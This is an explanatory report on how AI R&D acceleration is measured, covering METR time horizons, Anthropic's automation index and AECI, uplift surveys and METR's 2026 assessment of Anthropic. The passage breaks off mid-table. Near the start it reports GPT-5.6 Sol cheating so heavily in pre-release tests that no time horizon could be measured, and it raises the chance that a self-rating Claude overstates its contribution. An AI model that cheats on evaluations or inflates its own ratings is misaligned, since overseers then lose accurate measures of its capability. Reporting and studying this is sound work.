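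The cost of testing also keeps growing. METR finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year. To stay equally far ahead of the models a year later, testers would need 320-hour tasks, and a set of 50 would take 32,000 hours of human work. Each task would take a full-time specialist eight weeks, and the models' horizon would grow by about another 40 per cent in that time. Testers could save money by using fewer tasks or by estimating how long humans take, but either would make the results less certain.

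Cheating can make even a sufficiently hard test unreliable. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found so much cheating that it couldn't produce a time horizon, R&D World reports. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Leaving such runs out, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, works when they are rare. When they are common, the remaining runs may come mostly from tasks too easy to be worth cheating on.

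### How much of the work does AI lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, measures automation in the company's actual research and development instead of using artificial tasks. Anthropic samples tasks from this work and has Claude rate each one on a six-step scale of automation, from AL0 to AL5. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

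The index covers real work, including jobs too vague for a benchmark, and nobody has to pay specialists to repeat the work for comparison. It also has plenty of room to rise before it reaches 100 per cent. But it doesn't measure capability alone, because the share of work also depends on how the company uses its models. If Anthropic told its staff to stop letting Claude lead projects, the share would fall to zero, though the models would be as capable as before. A low share therefore can't rule out a dangerous ability, and the rise since February could reflect better models, greater trust in them, or better tools for running them.

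A change in the mix of work can also raise the share of tasks that AI leads. Suppose a company does 100 research tasks and AI leads 10 of them. AI then makes small experiments so cheap that the company adds 25 more, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 tasks out of 125, or 28 per cent, although it hasn't taken over any task that people used to lead.

A high share of AI-led work can't prove that AI has reached the threshold either, because the tasks that people still lead may be the hardest. For example, AI could lead 95 per cent of the work at a company where people still chose every research direction.

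The ratings are another weakness because Claude is judging work done by Claude. If the model tends to overstate its contribution, the index will be too high. A new version of the rater could also change the result even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate some of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

The index is better suited to Anthropic's sabotage threshold because an AI system that leads a quarter of the research has many opportunities to interfere with it.

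## How is the speed of AI progress measured?

To measure speed, a developer needs two scores on the same scale and the time between them. A single benchmark rarely provides both scores, because a test hard enough for this year's models is far too hard for models from a few years ago, and the tests that suited those older models are now too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score very high on WinoGrande, an older and far easier test.

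Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind instead estimate a single capability score from many overlapping tests. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic uses its own version, AECI, to help decide whether it has met its speed threshold.

### One scale for models and tests

ECI relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Every model gets a capability, C, and every benchmark gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings as well as players. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

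Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. ARC-AGI is good at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML is informative over a wider range of capability.

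The formula also lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model A took only X and scored 50 per cent, and model C took only Y and scored 50 per cent. Model B took both, with 73 per cent on X and 27 per cent on Y. By the formula, B is 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's. If X's difficulty is 120, then A is at 120, B at 130, and both Y and C at 140. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A.

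Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the values that fit all of them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out the models' release dates and compute use, so the method doesn't force progress to look steady. Even so, the capability of the best models rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

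The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum score.

One number can't measure everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to beat the formula's predictions on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that uses images, while some of Google's did the reverse. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. This is a weakness for an AI R&D threshold, because a model that had improved only at AI research might hardly raise the index.

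### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced AECI in April 2026 alongside Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates it from the scores of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models have been tested on both the internal and external benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of results is weak, and AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

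To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the models that set a new company record when they came out. It picks one of them as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the earlier part of the trend and another to the later part:

Slope ratio = later slope ÷ earlier slope

A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. Ho and colleagues used the same ratio but selected the breakpoint by computer, whereas Anthropic tries three breakpoints.

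The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. The first five score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, a steady 10 points a year, and the sixth scores 135. The earlier slope is 10 wherever the breakpoint is, but the later slope (fitted by least squares, the standard method) changes:

| Breakpoint | Scores on the later line | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
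| Third model | 110, 115, 120, 135 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Fourth model | 115, 120, 135 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Fifth model | 120, 135 | 30 | 3.0 |

Depending on the breakpoint, the acceleration calculated from the same six scores can therefore fall short of a threshold of two, barely meet it, or far exceed it. A late breakpoint picks up a recent change more clearly, but the result depends on fewer scores. With the breakpoint at the fifth model, an error of four points in the sixth score would move the ratio from 3.0 to 2.2 or 3.8. Releasing the sixth model three months later would also lower the ratio, to 2.0, because its 15-point gain would have taken nine months instead of six.

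### Mythos Preview's jump

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year if the breakpoint is Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure comes mostly from a single gap of about two months between releases, so it is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic could progress over a whole year.

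Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models, and the ratio stayed relatively stable. It also repeated the calculation for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. If every new model had seemed to bend the trend when it came out, Mythos Preview's bend would have meant little.

The bigger problem was a shortage of hard tests. Most of the benchmarks were easier than Mythos Preview's level, where differences in capability have little effect on scores. Under the formula, on a test with a slope of 0.1, a model 30 points above the difficulty should score about 95 per cent and a model 40 points above it about 98 per cent. That 10-point difference in capability equals most of a year's progress at Anthropic's earlier pace, but it changes the score by only three percentage points, which a few badly written questions could hide. Saturation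 therefore makes it harder to measure speed as well as capability levels, although a combined index can remain useful for longer than any single test.

Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids picking tests to suit the answer but still favours abilities the company already cares about. It concluded that progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview and attributed this to human research, though the ratio cannot show whether that explanation is right.

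### A bend or a step?

A high slope ratio can mean that progress has permanently sped up or that a company has made one unusually large jump. The models released after Mythos Preview help distinguish the two.

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rises about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month's progress and within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also describes Opus 4.7 as almost exactly on the line, and Anthropic says the same of Opus 4.8, released in May. But Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show how the stronger model might affect later research.

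Three later models, all released before Claude Mythos 5.2 arrived in November, were above the old trend:

| Model | AECI (95% interval) | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 158.9 (156.2–162.8), as estimated in June | About 5.8 points above |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above by a similar margin |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above, the first Opus model to be so |
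| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | Above by a similar margin |

In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the old trend line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. If Mythos Preview had started a compounding acceleration, each new record should have been further above that line than the last. The gain between the two models was 2.4 points in about two months, or 14 points a year, close to the earlier pace. By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview's jump as probably a one-time event that had raised the trend line without making it steeper.

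The scores fit that description, but they are too imprecise to confirm it. From April to September, scores would have risen about 6 points at the old pace and about 11 at double that pace. The difference is only half the width of Mythos 5.1's error range.

A model's score can also change later, because Anthropic re-estimates every model whenever it updates the data. In September it put Mythos 5 at 159.5, down from 161.3 in June, and Opus 5 at 160.7, down from 162.1 in July. Anthropic says such shifts are well within its error bars. Still, the drop for Mythos 5 is equivalent to about seven weeks of progress, even though the model itself hadn't changed. Anyone setting a threshold at a fixed number of AECI points would have to specify which version of the scale they were using.

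The slope ratio stays high for some time after a one-off jump. Suppose the invented company follows its score of 135 with 140 and 145, returning to 10 points a year. With the breakpoint at the fifth model, the later slope is still 16 points a year one year after the jump, which gives a ratio of 1.6 even though the company is progressing at its old pace.

Anthropic's rule of counting only models that set a record adds to this problem. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, but they couldn't bring the ratio down because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. The rule makes sense because releasing a small, cheap model doesn't mean a company has slowed down. But it also requires judgement about what counts as a record. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the calculation, even though its score was nominally the highest, because it couldn't statistically distinguish the model from Mythos 5.

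### How often does the alarm go off by mistake?

Ho and colleagues tested the two-line method on simulated data, in which they knew whether progress had accelerated. When the pace of every model doubled and the scores were moderately noisy, the method detected the change within two or three months. Noise affected detection far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take about four times as long, but a fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

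In simulations of steady progress, the method still detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

Because the method raises so many false alarms, a single alarm is weak evidence. If a company initially sees a 10 per cent chance that its pace of progress has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to only about 23 per cent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic's version may have a different error rate because it uses far more benchmarks but only one company's few record-setting models.

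When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models from across the industry, they found that the pace of progress rose in spring 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detection. A company that used the earlier pace as its baseline would have seen the pace almost double. If it had set its baseline after the change, it would not see a doubling until the pace reached nearly four times the earlier one.

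### Measuring progress in compute

Effective compute offers another way to measure speed. A developer knows how much compute it used to train each model, so the difficult part is finding the multiplier for better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated it from capability scores with a simple equation, in which F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability a given percentage increase in compute adds, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from families of models of different sizes, each trained by one developer with the same data and methods. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth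 each year, halving it about every four and a half months.

That figure is very uncertain. The central estimates from the three Llama families were 4×, 5× and 20× a year, and the full range was 1× (no progress at all) to 50×. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the 20× family but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×. In 2024, Epoch AI had estimated from older language models that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, which implies yearly gains of between 1.8× and 5.3×.

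These uncertainties matter most for thresholds set at an absolute amount of progress. Anthropic's 2025 threshold was a thousandfold increase in effective compute in a year, intended to represent two normal years of progress. If k is 0.20, that increase adds about 1.4 units of capability, or 2.5 times the normal gain of 0.55 that Ho and colleagues found. If k is 0.12, it adds about 0.8 units, or 1.5 times the normal gain.

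Comparing two periods is more robust. If capability rose by 0.3 units one year and 0.6 the next, with the same amount of compute, dividing both gains by the same k leaves the ratio at 2. A company can therefore know that the speed of its algorithmic progress has doubled without knowing the speed itself. This works only if k stays the same. It may not, because some new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test for this in detail.

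### Measuring progress in doublings

A third measure of speed is the doubling time of METR's time horizons, which rate models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. Ho and colleagues note that METR found a possible change in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. That would be an increase from 1.7 to 3 doublings a year, a factor of 1.75, close to the factor of 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found in benchmark scores.

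The agreement is reassuring because METR builds its measure from timed tasks rather than from a collection of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues compared the two measures directly, a model's capability score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. But most of METR's tasks involve software, so a company whose models improved mainly at coding would appear to progress faster by METR's measure than by a broader one.

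The measured speed-up also depends heavily on the baseline. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means progress is 1.9 times as fast as at the old seven-month pace, but only 1.1 times as fast as at the four-month pace. METR's newer tasks are also longer and harder, which could account for part of any change.

### Steady in one unit, accelerating in another

Progress that looks steady on one common measure of AI progress can look accelerating on another, just as steadily rising scores seem to speed up when squared. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on a capability score, while their time horizon doubles every four months, or grows eightfold each year. The models also take a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1.

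| Year | Capability score | Score on the test | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 150 | 73% | 8 hours |
| 2 | 160 | 88% | 64 hours |
| 3 | 170 | 95% | 512 hours |

Progress is steady when measured by capability score. Measured by test score, it seems to be slowing down, with yearly gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points. Measured by time horizon, it accelerates, with yearly gains of 7, 56 and 448 hours. The company would meet a threshold for doubled speed every year if it counted in hours, but never if it used either of the other scores. The time horizon doubles three times a year, so its growth is steady on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, but accelerates on an ordinary scale, which counts hours.

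A capability threshold doesn't have this problem, as long as the company converts the threshold to the new scale too. Models reach it in the same year whether it is set at 160 points, 88 per cent or 64 hours, and the same would be true on any other scale that keeps models in the same order. A doubling in the rate of progress is certain to remain a doubling only if the new scale is a straight-line conversion of the old one, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. That kind of conversion multiplies the earlier and later slopes by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. This is why Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 as the scores for its two reference models can't affect the slope ratio.

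The measured speed of progress depends partly on the shape of the curve in the ECI formula. The formula assumes that a fixed gain in capability always multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same amount. With a slope of 0.1, every 10-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A curve with a different shape would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, so a trend that is straight in ECI could bend.

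There are two practical reasons to keep ECI's scale. First, capability scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so a point corresponds to about the same percentage increase in compute anywhere on the scale. Second, past progress forms a nearly straight line, so a change of pace is easy to see. But neither is a reason to think that every point matters equally for safety. A 10-point gain might turn a model from a hindrance into a useful research assistant, while the next 10 points might make little practical difference.

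A threshold for doubled speed therefore has to specify what is being doubled. Anthropic's policy does this indirectly, through an example. It describes doubled speed as 81-fold growth instead of ninefold, which implies that progress is measured on a logarithmic scale. If "double" meant twice the usual multiple, growth would be only 18-fold, or about 1.3 times the normal pace on that scale.

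## How much of a speed-up is caused by AI?

When a company's capability scores start rising faster, they show that progress has sped up, but not why. The company may have bought more computing power, hired more people, had a good idea, or got more help from AI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic makes clear that its threshold applies to AI's contribution to the speed-up, not to the overall pace of progress.

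Isolating AI's contribution requires estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Nobody can observe that, because a company can't develop the same model twice, once with AI assistance and once without.

Anthropic first checks whether overall progress has sped up. If it hasn't, the company can be reasonably sure that AI hasn't caused an acceleration, although AI may be offsetting a slowdown, which is the case Anthropic exempted in July. If it has, the company has to look for the cause.

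Even someone who knew every cause of a speed-up might not be able to say what share of it AI caused. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year. More chips alone would raise that to 12.5, AI alone would raise it to 16, and the two together raise it to 20. Giving up AI now would cut the pace by 7.5 points, so AI seems to account for 75 per cent of the 10-point increase. But if the company had adopted AI before buying the chips, AI would have added only 6 points, or 60 per cent. Anthropic's rule partly avoids this problem by comparing the current pace with the expected pace without AI. That ratio is 1.6 here (20 divided by 12.5), so the company would be below the threshold even though its pace had doubled and AI was the larger cause.

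### Who caused Mythos Preview's jump?

Anthropic concluded that AI hadn't doubled the company's pace of progress when Mythos Preview bent the trend upwards. It based this on interviews with researchers, the timing of the jump, a calculation using staff productivity, and the results of checking early claims about the model's discoveries.

In the interviews, the people behind the advances Anthropic could identify confirmed that they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal its research. It gave external reviewers more information, but other readers cannot verify the claim.

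The interviews also leave out small time savings spread across many people. An AI model that saves hundreds of people a few hours of debugging a week can speed up a company's progress without anyone crediting it with a discovery. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so they are more believable when they say it didn't help much.

The argument from timing is that Mythos Preview couldn't have sped up its own development. Any help from AI came from earlier models, so the jump is weak evidence of how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on the next ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause an even larger one. Timing is therefore a good reason to wait for more evidence, but it isn't reassuring if AI did cause the jump.

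Outsiders can check this argument against later models, but only with Anthropic's own scores. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the models released over the following months didn't make the trend steeper. Anthropic's August risk report also covered an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic may have built it for internal work without adding many general skills. A broad index might therefore miss the kind of improvement that speeds up AI research.

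Later evidence fits Anthropic's account of the jump. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that, by October, METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the company's current acceleration to AI but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it harder to say who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges a selection bias, because it followed up on positive claims. Checking those can shrink AI's apparent contribution but can't reveal contributions nobody noticed. The system card doesn't describe the individual claims,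 so outsiders can't judge them.

### From 4× productivity to 1.3× progress

Anthropic's remaining argument uses a survey that asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4× (an average that limits the effect of very high answers). Anthropic estimates that this uplift makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take about ten times as much uplift.

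It doesn't publish the calculation, but these figures are enough for a rough reconstruction. Suppose that progress depends on researchers' output raised to a constant power, a:

Progress multiplier = (productivity uplift)^a

If an uplift of 40 doubles the pace of progress, then 40^a = 2, where a is the elasticity, so a is about 0.19. An uplift of 4 therefore makes progress 4^0.19, or about 1.3, times as fast. This is an inference from Anthropic's rounded figures, and it assumes that the elasticity is the same at an uplift of 4 as at 40.

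Greenblatt finds the tenfold claim hard to believe. If "uplift" means that every employee does everything faster, then a 40-fold uplift should much more than double the pace. In Greenblatt's model, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

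| Assumption | Progress with 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as reconstructed above | 1.3× | 40× |
| Greenblatt's model, exponent 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| Greenblatt's model, exponent 0.55 | 1.75× | 5.3× |
| Greenblatt's model, exponent 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Greenblatt's understanding is that another model, from the AI Futures Project, would require an uplift of about 8×.

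Greenblatt also doubts that Anthropic's true uplift was close to 4×. Greenblatt's best guess, held with low confidence, is about 1.55×, which makes progress about 1.2 times as fast in the central version of the model. Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about the uplift and how much it affects progress, but their estimates of progress are nearly the same. However, someone who accepted Anthropic's 4× and an exponent of 0.7 would conclude that AI had already doubled the pace in April. Anthropic hasn't published the exponent, so outsiders can check only the arithmetic.

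Some of the disagreement may come from the word "uplift", which can mean different things. A fourfold uplift could mean that AI is as useful as making every employee four times as fast. It could also mean that AI is as useful as hiring three more people for every current employee, which is worth less because larger teams have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which could be true even if much of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick to do. If Anthropic's staff had this last meaning in mind, a survey result of 40× might be compatible with only a doubling of progress.

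### What stays slow

A job can't go faster than its slowest parts allow. In computing this is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own research in *When AI builds itself*. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

Overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time. If AI makes coding 10 times as fast, the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. For a researcher to do the same work four times as fast, AI has to speed up at least three-quarters of it.

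Anthropic ran into this when its staff began producing more code than colleagues could review. It now has an AI reviewer check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. So AI can sometimes speed up the step that has become the bottleneck, and p can grow over time.

Research judgement may be harder to speed up. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. An AI judge that was shown how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. In 127 cases where the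 researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic argues that this weakness may not slow progress much. Most advances come from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and AI is good at that. If people spend most of their time choosing directions while AI does the rest, each person can direct much more research.

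Computing power for experiments is another limit, and the one Davidson took most seriously. Promising ideas need testing at large scale. In April 2026, Anthropic had teams of AI agents study whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a problem that takes experiments on larger models to discover.

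How tightly compute limits progress depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Greenblatt's formula is of a type that economists call Cobb–Douglas, in which more labour always helps, though by less and less. The alternative Greenblatt considers is a CES function, which can put a ceiling on progress when compute is fixed. The table compares one version of each, with labour and compute weighted equally and no extra compute. (The CES version uses a harmonic mean.)

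| Productivity uplift | Algorithmic progress, Cobb–Douglas | Algorithmic progress, CES example |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| 40× | 6.3× | 1.95× |
| No limit | No limit | 2× |

The two versions are close enough at 4× that it might not be possible to distinguish them with noisy data, but they imply very different futures at 40×. In the CES example, research labour alone could never double the overall rate of progress, because it could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress while training compute kept growing at its old rate.

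Greenblatt leans towards a Cobb–Douglas model for increases of less than about 30×, but the exponents are personal estimates. The question is still open, although Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### Asking people how much AI helps

All these calculations require an estimate of the uplift, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the people using AI. When Anthropic asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 per cent and averaged 152 per cent, or about 2.5×. In March 2026, it surveyed 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat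 lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

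Such surveys overstate AI's contribution partly because people tend to think about speed when the company wants to know about value. A researcher might use AI to build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast, but the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4× and 2×.

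Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. In the two cases where it could see public results of the work, it was confident they had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research showing that people overestimate AI's help, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was also biased, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more objective view than the people doing the work.

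Lines of code are easier to measure than value but have a similar problem. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But AI may write longer code to do the same thing, and people take on different work when code takes less effort to write. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives it as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the company gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved work.

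The eightfold rise in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026 is a sign that the mix of work has changed. Thomas Kwa, whose model others at METR dispute, considers the case where every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If engineers had originally spent half their time coding, even instant coding could only double their code output, because they would still have to do the other work. An eightfold rise would require them to have originally spent at least seven-eighths of their time coding. If they spent less, projects must now contain more code for the same amount of other work.

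### Timing people with and without AI

A controlled trial doesn't depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in mature software projects they worked on. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Yet a typical developer felt about 20 per cent faster with AI, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

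These results are from when AI tools were much weaker, and experts working on projects they know well may benefit less than others. But the gap between perceived and actual speed is a good reason to distrust surveys, including the ones Anthropic uses.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the original study, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time (interval: 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero effect. Taken at face value, the central estimates mean that returning developers worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI and new developers about 1.04 times as fast, both far below 4×.

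METR (2026) thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low, because the study tended to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

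Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to record their time, because they worked on other things while an agent was running. Some produced work of a different quality when they had AI, so even accurate times might not have been comparable.

Surveys thus tend to overstate the uplift, and this kind of trial now understates it. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because people need longer to finish the same tasks without it. METR suggested running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed task. Its later pilot used a fixed task and compared two Anthropic models, so nobody had to work without AI.

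## What did outside assessors find at Anthropic in October 2026?

By October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR reached these conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and stressed how uncertain both were. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Within about a week, the company declared that it had met its own AI R&D threshold.

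### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR recommended that the company publish evidence beyond its staff survey, including earlier signs of AI progress. In the autumn, METR was able to study the company's records itself.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so press accounts of an eleven-week assessment are correct. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a longer list from METR, which also includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands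 for recursive self-improvement.)

The data included scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself for this assessment. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for information, though METR got more than it had expected.

METR (2026) tested one unreleased model under a separate, unpaid agreement. On 23 September, it recorded its observations on a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 ("Model 3 Early" in the assessment). It found the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The public learned of the model from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, almost seven weeks later.

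METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

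### How much faster?

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Since October 2025, scores have risen at 1.9 times their rate over the previous 19 months. News reports often describe this as twice as fast as "a year ago," which leaves out the 19-month baseline.

Anthropic's newer, unreleased models make a lasting change in the pace of progress more plausible, and they raise the estimated speed-up from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had reported earlier. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Anthropic had described the model in much the same way in September.

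METR could place these models on the same timeline as the others by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Using this date also avoids mistaking a delayed release for slower progress.

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
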